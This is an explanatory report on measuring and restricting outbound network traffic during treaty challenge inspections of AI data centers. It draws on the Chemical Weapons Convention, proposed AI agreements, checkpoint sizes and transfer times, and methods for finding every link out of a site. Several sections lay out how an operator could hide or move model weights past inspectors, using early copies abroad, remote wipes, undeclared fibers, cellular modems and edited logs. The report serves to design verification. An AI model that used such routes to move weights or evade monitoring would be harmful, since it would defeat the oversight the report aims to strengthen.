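# Measuring and restricting outbound network traffic during challenge inspections of AI facilities

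## Challenge inspections and the data an AI facility holds

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where another treaty party suspects a violation. Unlike routine inspections, which cover only sites that a state has declared, it can also go to undeclared sites. The best-known rules for challenge inspections are in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, and several researchers have proposed similar inspections for artificial intelligence (AI). At an AI facility, the thing worth hiding may be data, which can be sent out over an optical fiber while the inspectors are still on their way. Chemical plants mostly do not pose this problem. One possible remedy is to count, examine or stop the network traffic that leaves the site.

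No AI treaty with challenge inspections is in force, so the evidence on how measuring and restricting outbound traffic might work during one is indirect. It comes from the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published designs, a few small experiments, the security practices of AI companies, and calculations.

### The chemical precedent

Under Article IX of the CWC, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any location on another member's territory. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, and must identify the site, the treaty provisions in doubt and the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can block the inspection by a three-quarters majority, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.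 Otherwise the OPCW's Director-General sends a team, as small as the job allows, with no nationals of the accusing or the accused state. The inspected state, where the site is located, learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and can in some cases keep the team outside the perimeter for days.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, a note by the Director-General dated 7 July 2025, records that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the CWC took effect in 1997. OPCW teams have gone to Syria and elsewhere under ad hoc arrangements instead. The organization does train for challenge inspections, but the note reports that at the end of May 2025, 51 member states had yet to designate a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies a team could use. The CWC is therefore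 good evidence of what states were once willing to sign, but not that the rules work against a state determined to hide something.

### Watching the exits

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out the procedure, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The requesting state first draws a perimeter on a map, at least ten meters outside any building and without cutting through existing security fences. The inspected state can propose a different perimeter, but it must still give the inspectors access to everything inside the original one.

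Exit monitoring means recording what leaves the perimeter before and during an inspection. Under paragraphs 23 and 24, before the team reaches the site, the inspected state has to start collecting information on every vehicle that leaves by land, air or water. This information can be traffic logs, photographs, video or readings from the inspectors' chemical detection equipment. Alternatively, the state can let inspectors do the recording.

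Once the inspection team arrives at the perimeter, it takes over monitoring the exits. Inspectors identify the vehicle exits, keep logs, take photographs and film, and they may go to any other part of the perimeter, under escort, to check that nothing is leaving there. They may also inspect departing vehicles, but the inspected state can restrict what they see inside as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspicion. Paragraph 27 allows sensors, random checks and sample analysis if both sides agree to them. Inspectors must do all of this within a 50-meter-wide band around the outside of the perimeter. Under paragraph 30, they may not search departing staff or their personal cars.

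These rules suit objects that have to be moved by truck, such as drums, munitions and pieces of production equipment. The word "data" appears in them once, referring to readings from chemical detection equipment, and they contain nothing about network cables, radio links or storage devices. Inspectors would have no right to stop an engineer who walked to her car with a solid-state drive in her coat and drove home.

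An inspection team might be able to bring in network instruments as "sensors", since a device that counts bytes is a sensor on a generous reading, and a buried cable has to cross the 50-meter band somewhere. But the paragraph that allows sensors requires the inspected state's agreement, so a state with something to hide could refuse. An AI treaty that copied Part X word for word would therefore let inspectors monitor outbound traffic only with that state's consent.

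### What the inspected state may cover up

Inside the perimeter, the CWC uses managed access, which is negotiated so that inspectors can resolve the concern while the inspected state protects unrelated secrets. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and seizures, and may take measures to protect national security. It may not use either ground to conceal a violation.

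Paragraph 48 lists permitted protections. Staff can remove sensitive papers from offices and shroud displays and equipment, including computers. They can log off computer systems and turn off "data indicating devices". They can limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present or absent, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the plant's processes from a sample. They can ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

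Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to offer other means of clearing up the concern. Paragraph 49 applies the same standard to any object, building or container that the inspectors could not fully examine. The state might meet it by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Inspectors at a chemical plant lose rather little when the computers are logged off, because they can still see tanks and pipework and take wipes and samples of air and soil around the perimeter. At an AI facility, the computers are what they came to inspect. Server racks seen from a doorway look much the same whatever the machines are doing, and a machine with a blank screen keeps computing. If an AI treaty kept the right to log off, an inspection would depend almost entirely on the duty to offer inspectors an alternative.

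An operator (the company or agency that runs the site) who will not show inspectors a model or its records might instead let them count the bytes that leave the building. This would also fit two rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) fairly well. Paragraph 45 requires inspectors to use the least intrusive method that does the job, and paragraph 44 bars them from seeking or keeping information that is clearly unrelated to the suspicion. Counting bytes would avoid collecting the many private customer exchanges that a full copy of a busy site's traffic would contain. This reasoning extends the CWC's logic to a case its drafters did not address, and a future treaty could set different limits.

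### What an AI facility holds

A large AI facility is a data center filled with accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic that AI models need. The most familiar are graphics processing units such as Nvidia's H100. Developers use thousands of accelerators together to build a leading model.

The model itself is a very long list of numbers called weights. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. During training, accelerators process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights. The operator saves checkpoints along the way, each containing the weights at that point and usually the extra data needed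 to resume training from there. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference.

During training, accelerators constantly exchange weight updates with one another, so most of the traffic stays inside the building. Inference for outside users brings requests in and sends answers out, and text answers are small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a proposed restriction based on this difference. A group of 128 chips would have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else, with enough bandwidth for text answers but not for the updates needed to train jointly with other groups.

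Egress is data that leaves the site over any link. The network perimeter is the set of points where data can leave, and it may not match the fence line that CWC inspectors would patrol.

Weights are an awkward thing to inspect for. A drum of nerve agent that leaves a plant is no longer at the plant. A copy of the weights can leave while the original stays where it was, so inspectors who find a model on the premises have learned nothing about whether another copy has gone. Or the operator can send the copy away and delete the original, and then the evidence of a forbidden training run is gone too. (The operator can also just delete it, in which case there is no outbound traffic to measure.)

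A copy of a model's weights remains usable after it leaves the facility. Scher and Thiergart point out that many policy goals depend on monitoring inference, which is hard because it requires knowing about every running copy of the model. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights inside one data center with strong security and monitor that data center closely. A single transfer of the weights out of the data center, before or during an inspection, would defeat this approach.

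### Inspections in proposed AI agreements

Researchers have suggested several forms of on-site inspection for AI, not all of them challenge inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers visits to declared data centers, where inspectors would compare chip identifiers with an inventory, check total computing power against a limit and examine records of large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an international agency whose inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Such limits are largely meant to protect trade secrets. According to the same paper, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing its trade secrets. *Verifying International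 Agreements on AI* (2025) is closer to the CWC model and describes using satellite images and open sources to guide inspections of suspect sites for undeclared clusters of AI chips.

Whether such visits are feasible today depends on how much they are meant to achieve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers, including surprise visits, as currently deployable. It also cites a four-level auditing scheme by Brundage and colleagues, who place short-notice inspections in the highest level and judge their highest levels not yet feasible. The two ratings are compatible because the top level also includes destructive testing of hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, both of which are much harder than getting inspectors into a facility.

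The most detailed provisions considered here are in a 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. MIRI is a research nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft is a proposal that no government has signed. In its *Summary*, a short version from May 2026, MIRI calls the draft an example and does not expect states to adopt it in one step.

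The draft would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. States would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Challenge inspections are for when somebody has credible information that a state is cheating.

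Any party to the draft agreement could request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. Under the CWC, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it. Read literally, the draft's rule would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own soil, and most frontier AI development happens in those two countries. The draft would also let each country verify compliance independently, using its own intelligence services. This would reduce the problem but would not give anyone a right of entry.

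After an inspection was approved, the inspected state would have 24 hours to grant access. Both the inspected and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors, and no state would face more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit. During the 24 hours, other parties could put the site under surveillance, and their officials could inspect "any people or vehicles leaving the site". This is stricter than the CWC because it covers people, so the engineer with a drive in her coat could no longer count on getting it past the gate. But the provision still doesn't cover data sent out over the network. The draft's restriction on removing data from facilities where monitored training takes place applies only to inspectors, who may not carry out data or storage devices.

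The draft has no checklist for a challenge inspection, but its list of violations that whistleblowers might report is a fair guide to what inspectors would look for: concealed chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification and false declarations. An operator would find it very hard to clear several thousand accelerators, with their power and cooling equipment, out of a building in a day. But proof of what the accelerators had been doing would consist mostly of training code, logs, checkpoints and finished weights, all of which the operator could delete or send elsewhere.

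The draft does provide for network measurements, but to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. At declared facilities, continuous verification may include measuring power, heat and networking characteristics. For the same purpose, the coalition's technical body could limit the bandwidth between chips, or between the chips and their data center's network. Scher and colleagues compare perimeter monitoring of data centers with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors outside a former missile plant could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile. They expect power draw, heat and network bandwidth to give "some clues" about what a data center is doing, but think reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors inside, tamper-proof cameras or mechanisms on the chips.

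Scher and Thiergart had already raised joint monitoring of a data center's network traffic in their November 2024 report, which they posted again in June 2025. They wrote that it "may also be desirable", but left it out of scope for the section in which they raised it.

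## Data leaving a site, and how fast it can leave

A data exit happens when data crosses the network perimeter and somebody outside gets a copy. The original stays on the site until somebody erases it, so an operator who wants to hide a forbidden model but keep it for later must transfer a copy out and delete what remains. Only the transfer crosses the network, so a meter on the outbound links would show nothing unusual during the deletion.

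Four cases show how much of an operator's possible conduct falls outside this definition:

- **A copy already stored abroad.** The data exit took place weeks ago. During the inspection the operator only has to delete, and outbound traffic looks normal because it is normal.
- **Deletion without transfer.** There is no data exit at all. The operator gives up the model to get rid of the evidence.
- **Encryption in place.** The operator scrambles the files and leaves them where they are. The evidence is still in the building, but inspectors can't read it without the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so no count of bytes would reveal whether it had gone out.
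- **A wipe ordered from outside.** A manager in another country sends a command and the servers erase themselves. The traffic that mattered came in, and perhaps a short confirmation went out.

A count of outbound bytes could help with the copy stored abroad, if counting was already under way when the copy left. It would not help in the other three cases.

The argument for watching egress during a challenge inspection needs six premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

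1. The evidence or asset that concerns the inspectors is data on the site.
2. The operator can save it only by sending it out.
3. The sending happens while someone is recording.
4. Someone watches every exit.
5. The record is true.
6. Someone can tell a forbidden transfer from the site's routine traffic.

Premises 4 to 6 are about measurement and its interpretation: whether anyone has found all the links, whether the counts are reliable, and whether a transfer stands out. Premises 1 to 3 depend on what the operator has, how well it prepared and when recording starts, so even perfect instruments would not make them true.

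### What the operator would want to save

Whether the evidence is data depends on the accusation. Most of the proof of a forbidden training run is data, but concealed chips are not, so a network meter is irrelevant to inspectors looking for them. Some of the proof of a training run may be elsewhere, such as in the electricity company's bills or the memories of former staff, where the operator can't easily delete it. A company could also keep its accelerators in one building and its stored files in another, and inspectors who picked the first building would find little data to preserve once someone had switched the machines off.

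Premise 1 groups evidence with assets, but an operator would treat them very differently. The operator can delete incriminating logs instead of sending them abroad, whereas weights are worth saving because they are expensive to produce and useful afterwards. Egress monitoring therefore mainly shows whether a copy of the weights has survived elsewhere, and it offers almost no protection against the loss of evidence.

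How much an operator would lose by deleting its only copy of a model depends on the size of the training run. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that develops verification technology, estimates that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours, or roughly 32,000 accelerators working for three months. (This is a rough guide, because it comes from an appendix that the company generated with an AI research tool.) An operator would want to avoid repeating a run that large. But the ban in MIRI's draft begins at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which on the same assumptions takes about 69,000 GPU-hours, or three days on 1,000 accelerators. An operator could delete such a model when it heard about the inspection and train it again after the inspectors left, provided it still had the accelerators, the code and the training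 data.

Premise 2 also fails if a copy of the model is already outside the site, and operators have ordinary engineering reasons to make one. Large training runs crash often. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on compressing checkpoints, cites eight crashes a day for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 and notes that researchers typically save a checkpoint every few hundred steps so that they can restart. An operator with a second site could routinely copy each checkpoint there, and would then risk losing only the progress since the last save when an inspection notice arrived. A finished model that serves customers from several data centers has already left the site where the developer trained it.

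An operator would therefore have to send a model out in a hurry only if the model was expensive and still in training or just finished, all copies were at a single site, and the operator had no plan for an inspection. That could well happen, since companies are not always prepared. But an operator that knowingly breaks a treaty has a stronger motive than most to prepare.

### The size of weights and checkpoints

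The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the space each one takes up, so the same model can be much smaller in one number format than in another. Ergo, an open model that Amazon (2026) released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. According to *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, an article on the technology news site eTeknix, the download is 2.22 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes) in BF16, which uses two bytes per parameter, 1.17 TB in MXFP8, which uses about one byte, and 626 gigabytes (GB) in MXFP4, which uses little more than half a byte. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* describes the MXFP4 version as the default and gives its minimum hardware as four of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. Someone who received a smuggled copy of a model like this would therefore not need a data center to run it.

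Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the developer's own description (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Its size on the download site Hugging Face is 1.56 TB, according to a post on Willison's software blog (*27th July 2026*, 2026). That is smaller than the BF16 version of Ergo, although Kimi K3 has more than twice as many parameters.

Outsiders mostly have to guess the size of closed models. Lucid Computing assumes 6 trillion parameters for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, or 6 TB at one byte per parameter. If that is about right, the weights of today's leading models take up roughly from just under 1 TB to 10 TB, depending on the model and the format.

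A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger than the weights, because the training program must store more about each parameter than its current value. Most developers adjust the weights with some version of an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent corrections and one of their squares. Together these determine how far the next step should go. The program also keeps a more precise copy of each weight, since many corrections are too small to change a 16-bit number.

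*TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints efficiently, puts the size of a resumable checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, and the precise copy and the two averages, which are 32-bit numbers, take 4 bytes each. The total is seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same factor of seven as a minimum. At 14 bytes per parameter, a resumable checkpoint would be about 15 TB for a model with Ergo's number of parameters and 39 TB for one with Kimi K3's. We calculated these sizes because neither developer's published figures include the size of its training checkpoints.

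Reports from current training work are consistent with sizes of this order. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (November 2026), a paper on training models with trillions of parameters, describes software that saves both the model and the optimizer state and stores low-precision weights in BF16. One of its test models is an internal model with 2 trillion parameters, whose checkpoint would be 28 TB at 14 bytes per parameter.

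Developers have commercial reasons to make checkpoints smaller, so an inspectorate could not treat 14 bytes as a constant. *BitSnap* reports shrinking the saved model by a factor of 16 and the optimizer state by a factor of 2. If both factors held for the 15 TB checkpoint, it would shrink to less than 7 TB.

An operator in a hurry may not need to send the optimizer state, because running a finished model doesn't require it. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential for further training, while *LLMTailor* says only that omitting it can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. An operator might accept that risk. It could also send a compact version of the weights first, then the rest of the checkpoint if time allowed.

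### How long a transfer takes

The time a transfer takes is given by:

time = size / usable rate

Network engineers measure rates in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so 1 TB is 8 trillion bits, which take 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

| Amount of data | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2 h 13 min | 13 min 20 s | 80 s |
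| 10 TB | 22 h 13 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min 20 s |

The table assumes that the full stated rate is usable, which is optimistic for the sender. The slowest part of the path sets the usable rate. That may be the storage system that reads the files, the outbound link (less the capacity taken by other traffic), or the machines that write the data to disk at the far end. If only half the stated rate is usable, every transfer time in the table doubles.

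The facility's internal network is unlikely to be the slowest part of the path out. The test system in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* has a nominal bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second (800 Gbit/s) for each accelerator between its groups of accelerators, which is eight times the fastest rate in the table. An operator can also split the files across several outbound links to combine their rates.

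The 626 GB version of Ergo would take 50 seconds to leave the site at 100 Gbit/s. A full 39 TB checkpoint for a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 52 minutes at that rate, nearly 9 hours at 10 Gbit/s, and about 87 hours, or more than three and a half days, at 1 Gbit/s.

### The chemical weapons timetable

The CWC's timetable for challenge inspections is much slower. Most deadlines in the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site run from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. The right-hand column below adds the minimum 12 hours' notice to show how long the inspected state has known the site's location.

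| Step | Deadline, counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry | Time since notice, if notice was 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state starts recording vehicle exits | 12 h | 24 h |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 h | 48 h |
| Team gets access inside the perimeter | 108 h | 120 h |

These are the latest times the treaty allows. An inspection could go faster, and at declared facilities it must. The team must reach the perimeter of a declared site within 24 hours of landing, and for most declared sites the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may then take no more than three hours. If notice came 12 hours before landing, the team would get access to those sites within 39 hours of the notice. The 108 hours for other sites allow time to dispute where the perimeter runs. Getting the team there can take up to 36 hours, and another 72 can pass before the inspected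 state's version of the perimeter becomes final.

Some states might also get more than 12 hours' warning. The accusing state submits its request to both the Executive Council and the Director-General. The request names the state to be inspected, but the exact location can follow later. An accused state with a seat on the Council, or an ally there, might therefore learn that inspectors were coming before it learned which site they would inspect.

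Every transfer time in the earlier table is shorter than 24 hours. An operator who started sending 10 TB over a single 1 Gbit/s link when the notice arrived could therefore finish before the inspected state had to record anything. At 100 Gbit/s, the operator could send the same 10 TB more than a hundred times in that period. Once the state's duty to record begins, it covers only vehicles.

Meters that inspectors bring could start counting as late as 48 hours after the notice. They would miss the most likely transfer, because an operator who wants to save a model has a strong reason to send it immediately. Faster inspections would help little. MIRI's draft gives the inspected state 24 hours to grant access, which is long enough to send 10 TB at 1 Gbit/s, and no inspection team can reach a site before an 80-second transfer finishes.

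Meters that start only when the team reaches the perimeter at hour 48 could still detect some transfers. The 87-hour transfer of a full checkpoint over a slow link would be only a little more than half done by then. If the operator stopped it, the recipient would have part of a checkpoint, which might not be usable until the rest arrived. An operator might also hesitate, or decide to send the model only after learning from the inspectors' questions what they suspected. The meters could record or discourage such a transfer, but they would not show what had left the site in the first two days.

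### Records that start before the notice

Someone must already be recording when the notice arrives to cover the hours just after it. The CWC offers a limited precedent by requiring the inspected state to log vehicle exits before the inspectors reach the site. An AI treaty could extend that duty to network links and start it earlier. There are three ways to do this, none of them tested in a challenge inspection.

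One option is to install permanent meters that count outbound bytes all year and keep the totals in case of an inspection. The nearest published design is Lucid Computing's, although its purpose is to make large secret training runs uneconomic by permanently limiting the traffic in and out of each group of 72 accelerators. Its devices would need to measure only total throughput, without capturing or analyzing the content. They could be standard commercial products, and each side could install its own on the same link so that neither had to rely on the other's. Cameras, special server enclosures and random spot inspections would protect the equipment. The company says it has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

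For a challenge inspection, the meters would have to be on the links that leave the site, even if they were on other links too. They would then record transfers made long before the notice as well as just after it. If an operator copied one 15 TB checkpoint abroad every day, this would add about 1.4 Gbit/s to the site's average outbound traffic. A standing meter would include that in its totals, though whether anybody would notice depends on how much the site normally sends. Standing meters therefore help against an operator storing a copy abroad before the notice, which is otherwise the easiest way around egress monitoring.

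The meters' main weakness is that they would exist only at sites states had declared, so inspectors would find none at an undeclared site.

Retained operator logs would be much cheaper. Data centers generally already count the traffic on their links for billing and to diagnose faults, and a treaty could require operators to keep these counts for a year or more. Storage would cost practically nothing, because one 8-byte total per minute takes up about 4 megabytes per link per year. But the suspected operator writes the logs, and under the CWC's timetable it could have two days to edit them before inspectors reached the perimeter.

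The operator could partly remedy this by sending the inspectorate a daily hash of its log, a short fingerprint that can later prove the log unchanged without revealing its contents. The operator could then no longer rewrite last week's figures undetected after receiving notice of an inspection. It could still record false figures every day, so the hashes would protect only against changes made after they were sent. The telecommunications company at the other end of the link may have its own counts, which would be a useful comparison in countries where that company is independent of the operator and the government.

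Meters and traffic logs would not prevent deletion. A treaty could impose a duty to preserve data that takes effect automatically when the inspected state receives the notice. The operator would then have to stop erasing checkpoints, logs and code at the challenged site until the inspection ended. States should find this duty easier to accept than a right to read the files. The CWC lets a state log off its computers to protect secrets, and an operator could do that and still keep everything on its disks while the two sides negotiated what inspectors might see. The duty would have to bind the company's staff everywhere, including at its headquarters abroad, to cover a wipe ordered from outside.

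A preservation duty makes deletion itself a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what the missing files contained. It does not physically prevent deletion, and inspectors would still need a way to know that files were missing, such as an inventory, the storage system's records or a gap in a numbered series of checkpoints. An operator could also claim, sometimes truthfully, that the files were deleted by accident or by hackers.

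The duty would also burden honest operators, who routinely erase old checkpoints to make room for new ones. If an operator saved a 15 TB checkpoint eight times a day, matching the number of daily crashes during Llama 3.1's training, and could erase none of them for the 120 hours between notice and access, it would accumulate more than 600 TB. Under the CWC, exit monitoring may not unreasonably hamper a facility's normal operation. A similar limit might let the operator keep one checkpoint a day and erase the others, with a record of each erasure.

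At declared sites, standing meters and a preservation duty would work well together, since the meters record transfers and the duty covers deletion. Retained logs would be a cheap check on the meters, and a substitute at sites too small to justify them. Inspectors would be much worse off at an undeclared site, where the only logs would be those the operator had chosen to keep and the preservation duty would apply to people already ignoring the rest of the treaty.

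An AI treaty could penalize missing records. If it kept the CWC's "reasonable effort" standard for states that limit access, it could specify that a state has not met the standard when a site above a certain size has no traffic logs. Missing logs should not count as proof that weights had left, because disks fail and some companies keep poor records. But the penalty for missing logs would have to be close to the one for the suspected violation. Otherwise an operator that had just sent a forbidden model abroad would be better off destroying its logs than handing them over.

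## Finding every link out of the site

A meter or log covers only its own link. If the operator has an undisclosed fiber, it can send a model out over it while every meter shows normal traffic. Egress monitoring therefore depends on premise 4, that someone monitors every link out of the site.

Published monitoring designs tend to assume that data has no unmonitored way out of a site, instead of showing how to ensure it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The argument requires that data has no other way out, but the paper leaves the physical monitoring that would ensure this to other work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) also treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites.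 A challenge inspection team would have to find the links itself, at a site it had probably never seen.

### Where the network perimeter runs

In a CWC challenge inspection, "perimeter" means an external boundary, according to the definitions on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The network perimeter, all the points where data can leave, is harder to draw. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could jointly monitor data center gates for stolen chips within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. But fences don't stop data from leaving through buried cables.

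Many companies run several buildings as one network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable state hackers, allows a single protected network to span several data centers and remote offices joined by encrypted links. The standard calls this network "air-gapped" because it has no connection to external networks. An operator could therefore truthfully say that its network has no outside connections, even though it reaches an office in another city.

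In leased space, the inspected site's perimeter can run through the middle of a room. Shah and Feldman write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that over 90% of public data centers rent racks to several companies at once, and that these sites account for roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. The tenants share electricity, cooling and network connections, and landlords rarely disclose who the other tenants are. A short cable to another tenant's rack would be a link out of the inspected site, even if it stayed inside the building.

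The equipment that connects a site to the outside may be in a different building from the accelerators. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues put the boundary at the router that connects the data center to the long-distance backbone, which also carries traffic to the company's other locations. If that router is in a separate building, inspectors' counts there could include traffic from other buildings. They would also miss traffic on any fiber that leaves the accelerator hall without passing through the router.

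A workable rule would be to count a link as an exit whenever inspectors can't examine the place where it ends. A link to a sister site would then count as an exit, whatever the operator calls it. This rule creates more exits than drawing the boundary around the whole company network would, but they are all at the challenged site, where inspectors can reach them.

The rule is awkward for companies that train one model across several sites, because those sites routinely exchange large amounts of data. A reader of Cankaya's forum post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suspected that a verification agreement would have to forbid such training, since nobody could be sure that data sent between the sites wasn't also going elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar restriction to prevent theft. They would keep each group of machines with direct access to protected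 weights inside one facility and use encrypted physical media for large data transfers between groups. They acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a modest precedent for setting the perimeter. If the accusing state's proposed perimeter breaks the treaty's rules for perimeters, the inspection team redraws it. An AI treaty could set similar rules for the network perimeter and let inspectors add any link missing from the operator's drawing.

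### Kinds of link

The following table rests on ordinary network engineering, since nobody has yet searched an AI facility for links under a treaty.

| Link | What inspectors would look for | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier fiber | Cables entering from the street, the carrier's termination equipment, circuit labels | The telecommunications company; in leased space, also the landlord |
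| Private or unlit fiber | Spare strands in known cables, unlabeled conduits, manholes near the fence | The owner of the duct; the office that issued the digging permit |
| Backbone links to sister sites | Long-range optical equipment, router ports assigned to other company sites | The operator; inspectors at the other end, if the treaty admits them |
| Management networks | Separate switches, remote-administration ports on servers | The operator; contractors who maintain the machines remotely |
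| Cellular | Modems, SIM cards and small antennas, sometimes inside other equipment | Mobile network companies |
| Satellite | Dishes or flat antennas with a clear view of the sky | The satellite company; the radio regulator |
| Microwave | Dishes on a roof or mast that point at another structure | The radio regulator; the owner of the other structure |
| Building controls and power meters | Network cables or modems on chillers, generators, fire alarms and electricity meters | Maintenance contractors; the electricity company |

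*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides a data center's computing environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management, which can guide part of this search. The access zone connects to outside networks and includes data transfer nodes, which are machines for moving large datasets in and out quickly. An inspector looking for the fastest route out would start there. The management zone holds the systems that administrators use to configure and monitor everything else. The draft leaves the site perimeter and the power and cooling controls to a separate project, so an inspector who used it as a checklist would not check equipment such as the chillers for outside links.

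A link's declared purpose is a poor guide to how much data it can carry. An electricity meter needs to send only a few numbers an hour, but an ordinary network cable connecting it to the outside might carry 1 Gbit/s. Inspectors should rate each link by the maximum speed its hardware could support.

Slow links also matter if there are enough of them. A cellular modem uploading at an assumed 20 Mbit/s would take 2.9 days to send the 626 GB version of Ergo. Ten modems would take about seven hours, if the local cell towers could handle the load.

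### Taking an inventory

Inspectors would start with the operator's network drawings, which should show every cable that enters the site, the number of strands in it and where each strand ends. These drawings would help a spy or saboteur, so the operator has good reason to protect them. Under managed access, inspectors could read them on site but not take copies.

The drawings may be out of date or false, so inspectors would next walk along the conduits, from the rooms where cables enter the building out to the manholes at the fence. They would open ducts and look for cables missing from the drawings. They would also check openings for water, power and air, since a fiber can run through any of them. A site built to the SL5 draft would be easier to search. The draft requires protected areas to be fully enclosed, bans wireless devices inside them, and requires hardened, alarmed conduits for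 cables that carry the most sensitive traffic out of them. But it is meant to help an operator keep thieves out, and it offers much less assurance about an operator who controls the construction and wants a secret link out of the site.

Inspectors next match fibers to ports. If a cable has 288 strands and the operator declares 24 in use, inspectors have to establish that the other 264 lead to no working equipment. They should also trace the cable from each active port on the site's routers and switches to its other end. This could reveal a cable that bypasses the panel where all outside fibers are supposed to terminate.

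Two standard telecommunications tests can check the results. A clip-on detector shows whether light is passing through a fiber, usually without disconnecting it. A reflectometer sends a pulse down the fiber and times the reflections from joints, breaks and the far end:

distance = speed of light in the fiber × time / 2

Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reflection that returns after 100 microseconds comes from 10 kilometers away. If the drawing shows the fiber ending 2 kilometers away, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy.

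Both tests have limits. A fiber that is dark during the test can carry data later, so inspectors would need to seal unused strands and check the seals before they left. A reflectometer measures the distance to the end of the fiber, but it can't identify who owns the equipment there or where that equipment sends the data next. Testing a fiber in use may also require special equipment or a short interruption, which the operator might refuse.

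A radio survey covers the wireless links. Inspectors would check roofs and masts for antennas and use receivers to search for transmissions. The visual search matters because a modem that is switched off emits nothing, and a narrow microwave beam can be hard to detect from the ground. Cankaya suggests permanent radio and sound sensors that would send inspectors only an alarm. These would catch a modem switched on after a survey, but only at a site that already had them.

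Carrier records provide the best check on the operator's account. A telecommunications company can list the circuits it supplies to an address, and a mobile carrier might notice ten modems uploading continuously from one building. These records won't show fiber the operator laid itself, and they are less reliable where the government controls the carriers.

### What fits into a few days

With adequate access to a moderately sized site, a team could read the drawings, walk the conduits, match ports and survey the radio spectrum within a few days. Fiber tests are slower. At two minutes per strand, testing 1,000 strands would take one person 33 hours, or three people 11 hours.

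Inspectors could start some of the work before they get inside. Under the CWC's slowest timetable, they might wait 72 hours at the perimeter for access. They could use that time to look for manholes and antennas from the 50-meter band around the site, and to run the radio survey if the inspected state agreed to the equipment.

Other steps need months or years of preparation. Carriers may be unable to release customer records without a legal basis, so a treaty would have to provide one in advance. Inspectors could keep earlier reflectometer traces for comparison, since a new joint in a fiber would change the trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests design checks to ensure that new data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Similar checks could record every conduit before builders pour concrete over it.

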